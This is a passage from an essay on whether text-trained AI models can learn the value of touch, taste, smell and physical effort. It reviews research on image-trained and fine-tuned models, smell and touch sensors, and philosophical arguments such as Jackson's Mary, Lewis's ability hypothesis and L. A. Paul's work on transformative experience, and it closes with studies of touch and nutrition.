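Xu and colleagues think they help with sight and with whatever is closely related to it. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM, since only GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images. For each of their 18 ratings, they measured how closely it goes with sight in people's answers. Words that people rate high for sight also tend to be easy to imagine (a correlation of 0.69), while sight and taste are practically unrelated. They then measured how much better the image-trained model agreed with people, after converting each correlation r with a formula that stretches out differences between high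 values:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The correlation for concreteness ratings rose from 0.71 with GPT-3.5 to 0.93 with GPT-4, a gain of 0.77 in z. For arousal ratings it was 0.64 with both models. GPT-4 improved most on the ratings most closely related to sight. How closely a rating was related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Agreement on touch also improved, and Xu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from images can carry over to touch, much as people can learn an object's shape by sight or touch.

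Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for sight. In their similarity tests, GPT-4 beat the average of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.14 for consonants. Because photographs contain no sound, the researchers attribute the gains to richer text. GPT-4 also beat the average by 0.16 for taste, but GPT-3.5 had the best score there, so that gain is due only to GPT-3's low score.

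The two results conflict less than they seem to. Marjieh and colleagues presented colours as hex codes, and a model could learn a lot about colour from photographs without getting any better at interpreting those codes. Xu and colleagues' result might have little to do with how things look or feel. People can see and touch a brick but not a theory, so a model that got better at telling physical things from abstract ideas would improve on concreteness, ease of imagining, sight and touch together.

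Comparing commercial models can't show whether images caused the improvement. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in much more than images, and OpenAI has published few details of how it trained them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, was about as good as GPT-4, so images may not have been necessary for most of the improvement.

### Matched models with and without images

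A fairer comparison gives the same written questions to a text model and to a version of that model also trained on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using pairs of open models and 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The test included no pictures.

| Text model | Sight: text only | Sight: with image training | Other senses: text only | Other senses: with image training |
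|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.6% | 35.3% | 52.4% | 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.4% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 39.9% | 41.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 52.8% | 54.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% |

Image training added an average of 2.3 percentage points across all the questions, which Yang and colleagues do not consider a clear advantage. The gain on sight questions appeared in all four pairs, so it may be real. But images may not account for all of it, because the extra training can also include dialogue practice, as it did for Qwen2.

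The strongest models did better on the other senses than on sight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 92% of the questions on hearing, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88% for a group of seven graduate students. The researchers had used Claude to draft questions, which may have helped it, but GPT-4o scored 91%. On sight, no model scored above 61%, while the students scored 85%.

Many of the sight questions required imagining a change, such as turning a 7 by 45 degrees and working out which way its opening faces. Questions about the body were also among the hardest. One asked whether a person standing with their hands behind their back has their elbows above or below their hips. A person who was unsure could stand up and try it, but a model would have to infer the answer.

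Yang and colleagues also checked whether models' vectors for sensory words were closer to a synonym than to an antonym. Image training again gave no consistent benefit. BERT, an old text-only model, did best with 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly every model put "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless". "Dry" and "wet" appear in similar sentences because both describe things like towels, which few people call waterless.

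Image training may do more to help a model use what it already knows. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) tested seven matched pairs of models on scenes described in words. If the description mentioned a dog, the question might be about an animal. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when the researchers replaced the right category with each of four wrong ones.

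The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs. But when the researchers asked directly whether one thing was a kind of another, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Similarities among concepts were also nearly identical in the two models, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The study was about categories, not sensations, but if the same is true of the senses, images could make a model more likely to use the information it already has about a shared meal while adding little to it.

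### Do models picture what they read?

People who read that someone hammered a nail into a wall tend to recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than a picture of a vertical one, even though the sentence doesn't mention the nail's direction. Many psychologists explain results like this with embodied simulation, the idea that readers partly re-create the experience a sentence describes.

*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) adapted these experiments for multimodal models. The models were sensitive to the colour and shape that a sentence implied, but not to size, orientation or volume. Despite their sensitivity to colour and shape, they couldn't fully account for people's responses to the same material.

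ViLT, which processes words and pictures together in one network, was better at predicting people's responses to shape than CLIP, which processes them separately, even though CLIP had trained on vastly more data. Both models are several years old, so the newest chatbots may do better.

Size and orientation matter for many bodily goods. "He carried his daughter up to bed" implies that she is small enough to carry and is probably leaning against him. A photograph could show both, but it couldn't show how heavy she felt to him as he climbed.

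### Training on people's ratings

Fine-tuning on human ratings costs much less than training on images. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensorimotor ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They made one version with English ratings and another with Dutch ratings, then used representational similarity analysis to compare the models with people:

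| Fine-tuning | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The Dutch ratings covered only the six senses, but they also improved the model's agreement with people about movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

Individual ratings became more accurate too. Wu and colleagues scored each word by 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the model's 11 ratings and people's. Fine-tuning on English ratings raised the average score from 0.16 to 0.41. If the errors were spread evenly over the 11 scales, a score of 0.16 would mean each rating was off by about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and 0.41 would mean about 0.4 points.

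One explanation is that the model had already learned the relevant information but its ratings didn't reflect it well. Ratings of 2,358 words contain little direct information about 1,572 different words, so the model must have learned most of what it needed beforehand. The transfer between languages also fits. Before fine-tuning, the model's ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08. It seems more likely that the model misinterpreted the scale than that it lacked information about which things people can see.

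Another explanation is that the model learned to imitate how people fill in a rating scale, for instance by rating most words near zero for taste. The test used the same prompt as the training, which would reward imitation. Results from a different kind of training also support this explanation. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on 800 of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The correlation between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the model tuned on English ratings. On five of the 11 scales, it did no better than the original model.

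Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their questions, and its score on held-out questions rose from 58% to 79%. It scored 100% on questions about the attributes of colours, while the students scored 66%. It matched the answer key so much better than people did that it had probably learned something about how the researchers wrote the questions.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and fine-tuning probably taught the model to report what it already knew on this particular scale. Wu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations, because how accurately the original model rated a word was almost uncorrelated with how accurately the tuned model rated it (−0.047). But they compared the models' answers, not their activations, and learning to use the scale better could produce the same result. Suppose the original model gave every word a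 3 for touch. It would look accurate for words that people also rated 3 and inaccurate for the rest, and that pattern would disappear once it used the scale properly. A more informative test would be whether a model tuned on ratings also gives better advice about, say, lifting a patient out of bed.

The gain was smaller for taste, where the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues point out that people rate most words below 1 for taste, so the ratings give the model little to learn from. People also agreed least about taste in Lee and colleagues' study of the same norms, so their disagreement probably explains part of the remaining gap.

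Even a perfect score on all 11 scales would leave out whether people enjoy an experience.

### Predicting taste from photographs

In *FoodSense*, Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues (2026) did ask about pleasure. They showed 8,382 people photographs from a set of 2,987 food pictures from the review site Yelp. Participants rated how each food was likely to taste, smell, feel and sound, from "very bad" to "very good". They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on the ratings and tested it on 438 new photographs.

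| Correlation with people's average rating | Taste | Smell | Texture | Sound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before fine-tuning | 0.217 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.263 | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, not fine-tuned | 0.312 | 0.158 | 0.233 | 0.280 | 0.246 |
| Gemma 3 27B after fine-tuning | 0.398 | 0.401 | 0.397 | 0.290 | 0.372 |

The fine-tuned model's average correlation of 0.372 was about as good as a single person's rating would achieve, because people disagreed a lot about these photographs. For taste, the reliability of one person's rating was 0.169, and the reliability of the average of about 21 people was 0.813. A randomly chosen person's rating would therefore correlate with the average at about √(0.169 × 0.813), or 0.37. A perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9.

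Some models had smaller average errors than the fine-tuned model because they gave nearly every dish a middling score, but scores that similar don't help anyone decide what to order.

The main limitation is that the raters didn't taste the food. Their ratings record how they expected it to taste, so a dish that looked delicious but arrived cold would still count as delicious. The ratings also leave out the eater's state, though the same burger might be wonderful after a day's hiking and unpleasant straight after lunch.

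### Smell sensors

An electronic nose contains gas sensors whose electrical resistance changes on contact with chemicals in the air. Tsonis, Wang and Kalogeiton (2026), in *What Images Cannot Say*, used a collection of 7,000 electronic-nose recordings from New York, each paired with a photograph. Each recording follows 32 channels, first in the surrounding air and then near an object. Given a recording, their model ranked the matching photograph first 6% of the time and in its top five 23% of the time.

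The task is hard partly because a smell can come from something outside the picture. Tsonis and colleagues therefore had another model describe each photograph and guess what else nearby might smell. They also reproduced an earlier system that trained without these descriptions. It had the right photograph in its top five 20% of the time, so the descriptions seem to have helped a little. The guesses were not very reliable, though. A second model judged 98.6% of them plausible, but a view of the scene from another angle confirmed only 32.2%.

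The sensors' readings drift over time and depend on humidity and temperature. More importantly for bodily goods, the sensors measure how chemicals affect them, not whether anyone likes the smell.

Text does contain information about which smells are pleasant. *AromaGen* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped English smell words by the contexts in which they appear in a collection of nearly three billion words. The map's main axis separated pleasant smells from unpleasant ones.

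Chen and colleagues also had a model turn descriptions of smells into mixtures of 12 base scents, which a device worn round the neck released. In a study with 60 people and 50 target smells, participants smelled the mixtures and picked the target from three options more often than chance. The wrong options were unrelated to the target, such as blue cheese and garlic for orange, so participants could choose correctly even if a mixture didn't smell much like the target. Participants could also ask for changes, such as "less sweet", and the revised mixtures seemed more similar to the target. The model relied on people to smell the mixtures and tell it what was wrong.

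### Touch sensors and robots

Liang lists several devices for recording touch, including sensor gloves and the GelSight and DIGIT sensors. GelSight and DIGIT use a camera to film a soft pad from behind as it presses against an object, recording fine details of the surface and how the pad deforms. Training on touch data can make a model much better at judging hardness and friction, as the *Touch-R1* results showed. But a touch sensor doesn't record whether a touch is welcome. A friend and a stranger could each put a hand on someone's arm with the same pressure, and the recordings might look the same.

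A typical robot recording combines camera images with joint positions, motor commands and sometimes force measurements. Such data could teach a model which objects a gripper can lift and which way a door opens. Xu and colleagues mention RT-2, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, as an example of progress in this direction. But a robot that carries shopping up three flights of stairs doesn't get sore fingers or want to sit down, so its recordings could show how much work the motors did but not why an old man might prefer to have his shopping delivered.

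Wearable devices come closer to recording how a body is doing. Liang includes physiological signals from phones and watches among the data future systems could use. A watch can record a rise in its wearer's pulse, but the cause might be fear, delight or climbing stairs. Researchers would have to ask the wearer which it was, so a learner would get its information about pleasure from the wearer's answer, with the pulse as supporting evidence.

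Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Liang describes modality collapse, in which a model comes to depend on one type of input and ignores the others. This seems a real risk for touch and smell, because there is far more text and image data to learn from than touch or smell data.

### What goes into the leading models?

The leading models of late 2026 take in images, and often sound or video, as well as text. Their developers disclose little about the training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it includes some touch or robot recordings. Robot recordings are used mostly in specialised models that control robots. Chen and colleagues note that some current models can process touch and physiological signals, but describe smell as "largely absent from the AI landscape".

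Scarce data also limits what sensors could contribute. Tsonis and colleagues' 7,000 recordings come from what they call the largest collection of its kind made outside the laboratory, but they acknowledge that it is far smaller than the web-scale datasets used to train image and text models. Preference training doesn't fill the gap either, because raters usually compare answers rather than report how a meal tasted or whether a chair hurt their back. The leading models therefore probably still rely mainly on what people have written about touch, taste, smell and physical effort.

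## Can the worth of a bodily experience be known without having it?

Even with sensors, models rely on people's reports of touch, taste and effort. Philosophers have long asked how much such reports can convey. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume says that nobody can form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

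The remark follows from Hume's theory of the mind. He calls sensations and emotions "impressions", and holds that ideas are fainter copies of them. People can combine ideas in new ways, so Hume could picture the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavement and ruby walls, without having seen it. But the simple parts have to come from experience. To teach a child what "sweet" means, a parent has to give the child something sweet.

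Hume counted pleasure and pain as impressions too. A man who has never eaten pineapple but enjoys peaches at least has an idea of enjoying fruit. If a text-only learner has never felt pleasure, on Hume's theory it has no idea of pleasure, though it could still learn that people choose pineapple over turnip.

### What does Mary learn?

Jackson's *Epiphenomenal qualia* (1982) gave the problem its best-known modern form. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, these facts cover the chemistry and the causes and role of each brain state. Then she leaves and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already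 knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

Jackson later rejected his own argument in *Postscript on Qualia*. He had come to think that the redness of red could in principle be deduced from enough physical information. Many other critics accept that something changes for Mary when she sees red, but deny that she learns a new fact.

One reply is that she gains abilities. Laurence Nemirow proposed this in 1979, and David Lewis developed it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread that he had never tasted. Knowing what it tastes like, he argues, means being able to recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining the taste, such as whether one would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, adds the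 ability to remember the experience.

Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts. One part is a data bank that stores what it is told, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of every pattern it is shown, so it can recognise the pattern later. There is no reason to expect such a machine to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description but no template, it lacks an ability. It still has all the information, though perhaps not "in usable form".

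A text-only learner is much like the data bank on its own. If Lewis is right, it need not lack any fact about how much a hug is worth, but it can't learn that worth by imagining one. But his qualification about usable form matters, because a planner needs to be able to apply what it knows.

The other main reply is that Mary gets a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists this as the "new knowledge/old fact" view. Philosophers often compare her to Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can fly. These are the same fact, since Superman and Clark Kent are the same man.

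Knowing a fact under only one description can still cause practical trouble. Before Lois learns that Clark is Superman, she won't shout for Clark when she falls off a building. A hospital's planning system might process the note "reduced oral intake" without connecting it to a woman who no longer enjoys her meals. But text can supply this connection, because nurses write about patients in both ways.

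Both replies, like Chalmers's argument that a being without senses could think, leave open whether a learner without an experience could know its worth.

### From what it is like to what it is worth

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that a person who doesn't know what an experience is like may be unable to judge its value. One of her examples, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), is the durian fruit. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats two of the reports she considers, that it "smells like dead rats" and that people either love it or despise it. On her view, a person who has never tasted durian cannot learn from either report what it tastes like or how much she would value it.

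Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, makes the same argument about having a first child. She starts from the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person picks the act A with the highest expected value:

EV(A) = Σ P(outcome | A) × V(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome and V is its value to the person choosing. The argument then runs:

1. She wants to choose by what the outcome would be like for her.
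2. The experience is unlike any she has had, so she can't know what it would be like.
3. Without knowing that, she can't rationally assign it a value.
4. So she can't calculate the expected value, and can't choose rationally in this way.

Paul argues that assigning probabilities to "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" is not enough to decide whether to try the durian, because the person would still need to know how intense the delight or disgust would be. Suppose both have a probability of 0.5. If delight is worth 8 and disgust −2, the expected value is 3 and she should try it. If they are worth 2 and −8, the expected value is −3 and she should not.

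The same problem arises for more cautious rules such as maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use maximin to choose a plain steak over an unusual seafood dish if she has had good and bad versions of both. But she can't use it to decide whether to try Vegemite for the first time, because she doesn't know how bad the worst outcome would be.

Paul objects to deciding whether to have a child by imagining the outcomes and assigning them values. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she allows that the decision can be rational. She also accepts that a big enough cash reward would make it rational to try Vegemite, whatever it tastes like.

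Paul also accepts that a woman could decide whether to have a child by using values given to her by a hypothetical perfect physical duplicate who had already had one, though Paul doubts the duplicate could convey what having a child is like. This concession matters more for a text-only learner because it implies that a report can convey the worth of an experience without conveying what it is like, at least if the person reporting is similar enough to the person deciding.

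### Can other people's reports stand in?

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the third step of Paul's argument. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, where visitors have an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it. Likewise, people who have never been tortured can rationally refuse to be tortured for a couple of dollars.

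Behaviour is also evidence of an experience's worth. An onlooker can tell that a dog bounding along a beach with its tail wagging is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. People can also judge an experience they haven't had by similar ones they have had. Someone who has hated every intensely salty and savoury food she has tried can expect to hate Vegemite once she hears that it tastes that way.

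Dougherty and colleagues think Mary's case is persuasive partly because it combines two kinds of ignorance. She doesn't know what seeing red is like, and she doesn't know whether it will frighten or delight her. Uncertainty about which experience one will have is ordinary. A man under a grey sky doesn't know whether he will walk home wet or dry, though he knows what both are like. Decision theory exists to handle such cases. They add that if Paul were right, almost no decision could be rational, since even accepting a first date has some chance of leading to parenthood.

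The appeal to similar experiences works better for people than for a text-only learner. Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) even credits Lewis with some approximate knowledge of the taste of Vegemite. But Lewis had eaten other salty foods. He pointed out that being told Vegemite is a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who hasn't tasted Marmite, and a text-only learner hasn't tasted anything.

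A text-only learner can still use the similarity between two foods by relying on other people's reactions. If people who complain about anchovies usually complain about Vegemite as well, the learner can predict that a particular anchovy-hater will dislike Vegemite. This requires only a record of who liked what, so the learner does not need to have tasted either food.

Paul has doubts about relying on other people's satisfaction. She imagines Sally, who has always expected a child to make her happy but stays childless because surveys suggest she would be better off. Paul finds it bizarre to ignore one's own preferences like this. Dougherty and colleagues reply that Sally isn't ignoring them, because the surveys are evidence about what would satisfy her. They seem right that other people's answers can be evidence about Sally, but it is harder to tell how much those answers show about her in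 particular, since the average parent may be nothing like her.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agrees it can be rational to accept other people's word in cases like the Mystery Closet, or a simplified durian case where half of those who try it quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. She thinks the problem arises when people value the same experience very differently. In a passage of *Transformative Experience* quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because an experience may also change what a person wants. A woman might correctly predict that her current self would hate parenthood, and then become someone who loves it.

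Paul's argument is about a person who chooses her own future by imagining it. A learner that plans other people's meals or care isn't doing that, so its inability to taste doesn't make its choices irrational in the way Paul describes. But because people differ, it still has to work out whose reports apply to the person it is planning for, as does a family doctor who has never given birth.

### May someone call a soup delicious without tasting it?

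In the philosophy of art, Richard Wollheim's *Art and Its Objects* (1980) named the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that, except within very narrow limits, one person can't pass them on to another. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, gives the example of a neighbour who says that her new car is red. It is fine to believe her, but according to the principle, it would not be fine to judge the car beautiful on her word.

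Many philosophers now think that aesthetic testimony can provide knowledge. People act as if it does when they book a restaurant because a friend loved it. Lopes, in *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, observes that most people who think a film star is attractive have only seen pictures, which are neither first-hand experience nor testimony. Others try to defend a weaker version of the acquaintance principle. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, responds to critics who cite conceptual art as a counterexample because a work that consists mainly of an idea might lose little when described. A description of a massage, by contrast, leaves out nearly everything people pay for.

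The philosopher Robert Hopkins considers the principle ambiguous, and the difference between knowing and claiming matters here. If a guest says "This soup is delicious" before tasting it, it sounds wrong, even if ten friends have praised the soup. But she can say "Everyone tells me it's delicious", and she has good reason to order it. Her first remark seems odd because it implies that she has tasted the soup, but this doesn't show that she lacks knowledge of how good it is. A text-only learner that recommended the soup would be in her position. It would mislead people if it wrote as though it had tasted the soup, but its recommendation could still be sound.

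A stronger version of the principle would be a greater threat. Livingston (2003), in *On an apparent truism in aesthetics*, suggests that even perfect descriptions of a thing can't enable people to gauge the value of experiencing it. That is plausible for a description of the soup itself, since a complete list of its ingredients and their temperatures might not show that it is wonderful. But a learner also has access to what people wrote after eating it and whether they went back.

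### Which parts of worth can reports convey?

The worth of a bath, say, has at least four parts, and written reports are better evidence for some than for others:

- Ranking: whether a person prefers a bath to a shower. People state such preferences all the time, and general judgements of good and bad are what models already reproduce best.
- Strength: how much better the bath is. Words like "heavenly" are poor measures of this, as Paul's point about "delicious" suggests, and some people call every bath heavenly.
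- Weight: whether the bath is worth half an hour's sleep or the cost of the hot water.
- Conditions: when its value changes. The same bath is worth more after a cold walk and much less during a heatwave.

A person's choices can show how strongly she values an experience, even if she never describes how it feels. Suppose we assign a value of 1 to a woman's favourite dinner and 0 to no dinner. She has no preference between a plate of durian and a lottery with a 30% chance of the favourite dinner and a 70% chance of no dinner. On the usual assumptions of decision theory, the durian is worth 0.3 to her. A text-only learner could calculate this from a transcript of her answers.

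People describe what they gave up for an experience, though they rarely write down their preferences about lotteries. A woman who writes that she drove an hour each way to hold her newborn nephew gives evidence of how much holding him mattered to her. That evidence needs careful interpretation, because she might also have wanted to see her sister or get out of the house.

The conditions that affect how good an experience is are probably the hardest part to learn from text. Writers assume that readers have bodies, so few explain that a third slice of cake is less enjoyable than the first. A person who has eaten too much cake can supply that from memory. Lewis's version of the problem is the most useful here because a text-only learner lacks this quick way of checking. The learner can still learn the same thing from accounts of people pushing their plates away.

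Having had an experience also helps people judge whether someone else's report of it is exaggerated. A man who has had migraines may believe a colleague who says she can't bear the office lights, while someone who hasn't may think she is making a fuss. A learner without that experience would have to look for other evidence, such as whether she also cancels things she enjoys. This is slower, but it avoids assuming that everyone values an experience the same way. Dougherty and colleagues point out that two people can have the same experience and value it differently, as when one prefers the taste of sugar and another that of salt. Someone who relies on his own experience may therefore be confidently wrong about someone else's.

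### The host who cannot taste

Is knowing how people rank their options enough to plan for them? Suppose a host has lost his senses of taste and smell but still cooks for guests. Over the years, he has learned how each guest ranks his dishes by noticing which ones they finish and which recipes they ask for. Could he plan as good an evening as a host who can taste?

With one guest and a free choice of dishes, he could simply make her favourite. With three guests and one pot, rankings aren't enough. Suppose their enjoyment of two stews, on a scale the host can compare between them, would be:

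| Guest | Lamb | Lentil |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 |
| Clara | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 20 |

Two of the three guests prefer lamb, so a host who only counted rankings would make lamb. But Anna and Ben would hardly mind lentils, and Clara would hate the lamb. The host also couldn't use rankings of dishes alone to decide whether to spend his last £20 on better meat or on a taxi home for Clara, whose hip hurts. And a ranking he learned in winter might be wrong in July.

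So a planner needs more than rankings of single goods. It is more plausible that rankings of whole evenings would be enough, since a preference for the cheaper stew and a taxi over the better stew and a bus already reflects Clara's hip. Even then, the host needs to compare how much the evening matters to different people. Economists have long argued about such comparisons, and being able to taste the stew wouldn't settle them.

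None of these mistakes comes from his inability to taste. A host with a perfect palate who knew only his guests' rankings would make the same ones, and the host who can't taste could avoid them by noticing that Clara had eaten nothing but bread. His disability would matter more while he was cooking, because he couldn't tell if he had salted the pot twice. That is a problem of detection, like the ones faced by people born unable to smell or feel pain, and somebody else could taste the stew for him.

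A text-only learner is worse placed than a host who can't taste the food he serves. The host sees a guest's face before she has had time to be polite, and he can try again next month. He also knows what it is to be hungry, to feel full and to be pleased that friends have come. He may rely on this knowledge more than he realises, for example when he waits to serve dessert until people have stopped leaning back in their chairs. A learner with only guests' thank-you notes would have far poorer evidence, because almost everyone writes that the food was lovely.

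### Dishes that nobody has tried

The host has only learned about dishes he has served. Someone who thinks acquaintance is essential could say this is the real limit. On this view, a learner can repeat the values people have reported but can't extend them to anything new, while a person who has tasted the ingredients can imagine a new dish made from them, such as Lewis's Vegemite ice cream.

The value of a new experience is easy to estimate when it lies between experiences that people have already rated. Hume allowed a similar exception to his rule. He thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could form an idea of the missing shade if the others were laid out in order from deepest to lightest. A learner can estimate value in a similar way without forming any idea of the experience itself. If people in a cold house rate their enjoyment of a bath at 5 when the water is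 at 36°C and 8 when it is at 39°C, a reasonable guess for 37.5°C is about 6.5. The same method goes badly wrong beyond the reported range, because the trend would give a rating of 18 for a bath at 49°C, which would scald them.

At the other extreme, even a person with a lot of relevant experience can't imagine certain new experiences. Smith, in *The Nature of Sensory Experience*, quotes the philosopher Frank Sibley on coconut. Coconut is somewhat sweet, but adding another basic taste to sweetness doesn't produce its flavour. Someone who knew sweet, sour, salty and bitter well couldn't work out from them what coconut tastes like, so he would have to ask people who had eaten it, as a text-only learner would.

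Acquaintance should help most in the remaining case, new combinations of familiar things. Someone who knows both Vegemite and vanilla ice cream can imagine them together and predict that she would dislike the result. Lewis thought such predictions were easy and reliable, but he probably overestimated their reliability. Many people would have rejected salted caramel after imagining it in the same way. A text-only learner could instead reason from reports that people like salted caramel, miso caramel and cheese with fruit, which all combine something sweet with something salty or savoury. Experiments could test whether this works better than imagining the taste.

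The models had trouble with smell mixtures in Makri and colleagues' benchmark. This gives some reason to doubt that the worth of a bodily experience can be known without having it, because someone who thinks that knowledge requires the experience would predict this kind of failure. But a person with a good sense of smell might also fail if they had only the two lists of ingredients.

A learner that knows why people value something can also use those reasons to predict how much they would value it in new circumstances. Blind people seem to have reasoned in a similar way about the colours of unfamiliar gems and gadgets. Although nobody has eaten dinner on Mars, a text-only learner could predict that after seven months of packet food, a crew there would give up a lot for a fresh tomato and would rather eat together than one at a time. It could infer this from what people in submarines, polar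 stations and orbit wrote about monotony and being far from home. A cook who had eaten tomatoes all her life would know how they taste, but she too would need those accounts to judge how much the crew would want one.

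## What would a text-trained learner get right and wrong about touch, food, movement and physical presence?

For the touch, food, movement and company of ordinary life, a text-only learner can draw on published scientific trials and surveys as well as diaries and letters. The scientific papers are good sources of facts, such as how fast a pleasant caress moves, but much weaker evidence of what people would give up for one.

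### Touch

In *Coding of pleasant touch by unmyelinated afferents in humans* (2009), researchers stroked people's skin with a soft brush and recorded their nerve activity. Thin, slow nerve fibres called C-tactile fibres responded most strongly at 1 to 10 centimetres a second, the speeds that participants also found most pleasant. *CT-optimized skin stroking delivered by hand or robot is comparable* describes this as roughly the speed at which people caress each other. A text-trained learner can therefore state the speed of a caress, which most people have never measured.

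The number is an average, though. *Individual Variability of Pleasantness Ratings to Stroking Touch Over Different Velocities* (2020) pooled five studies in which 127 people rated strokes on the forearm at speeds from 0.3 to 30 centimetres a second. The group liked the middle speeds best, but this pattern was statistically significant in only 42% of the individual participants. A learner that knew the average could still be wrong about how a particular person likes their arm stroked.

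A text-trained learner might also misjudge when someone has had enough of being touched. In *Rapid and Unpredictable Shifts in Perceived Pleasantness of Continuous Affective Touch*, 81 women rated how pleasant the touch felt during ten minutes of stroking. Their pleasure declined on average, but age, childhood experience of touch, and how much a woman liked the person stroking her did not predict whose would decline most. A person giving a massage can find out when the other person has had enough by noticing her shift in her chair.

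The best evidence that touch does people good comes from Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*, who combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. Most of the studies tested massage for adults or kangaroo care for newborns, in which a parent holds the baby skin to skin. They measured each benefit with Hedges' g, which is, apart from a small correction,

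g = (average with touch − average without touch) / standard deviation

For adults, g was 0.52 overall. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received touch did better than about 70% of the people who did not. The benefit was larger for pain (0.69) and depression (0.59) and smaller for sleep. They also compared touch by people with touch by objects and robots:

| Who or what touched the adults | Physical health | Mental health |
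|---|---|---|
| People | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Objects or robots | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The difference in mental health is barely statistically significant, and Packheiser and colleagues warn that it could be a false positive because they ran many tests. The overall benefits may also be overestimated, because small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished and participants know whether they are getting a massage.

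A learner could report all of this accurately and still conclude, on too little evidence, that it doesn't matter who hugs a lonely man. Adults did benefit as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). But massage is very different from a hug, and in 442 of the 469 measured effects for adults, one person did all the touching, whereas a couple holding hands touch each other. Packheiser and colleagues also could not take into account how pleasant people found the touch, although they consider pleasantness a precondition for any benefit.

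Research closer to everyday life suggests that the person and the circumstances do matter. *An investigation of simulated and real touch on feelings of loneliness* cites a study of couples in which the amount of daily touch predicted wellbeing six months later. It also cites evidence that an embrace improves mood more in single people than in people in relationships, perhaps because single people get fewer embraces.

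Research vocabulary can also mislead a text-trained learner. Buono, Nygren and Bianchi-Berthouze (2025), in *Touch, communication and affect*, reviewed 36 studies of touch in healthcare. Researchers usually separate instrumental touch, such as taking a pulse, from expressive touch, such as holding a patient's hand. Buono and colleagues argue that this distinction may have hidden the social side of all touch. A learner that adopted it might treat washing a patient as a task for a machine and overlook the human contact the patient would lose.

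Some of the value of touch may never get into words. In *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value*, Pawling, Cannon and colleagues (2017) describe patients who have lost their larger nerve fibres but still have the thin ones, and who feel only a vague sensation when gently stroked. Pawling and colleagues therefore doubted that people's own reports could fully measure the value of such touch. If they are right, more diaries wouldn't help a learner much, but more trials and physiological measurements might.

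### Food

A text-only learner should handle nutrition better than any other aspect of food. Published tables list the iron in lentils and the vitamin C in oranges, and doctors have described at length the effects of lacking such nutrients. The learner could plan a week of meals that met all the nutritional needs of a man recovering from surgery.

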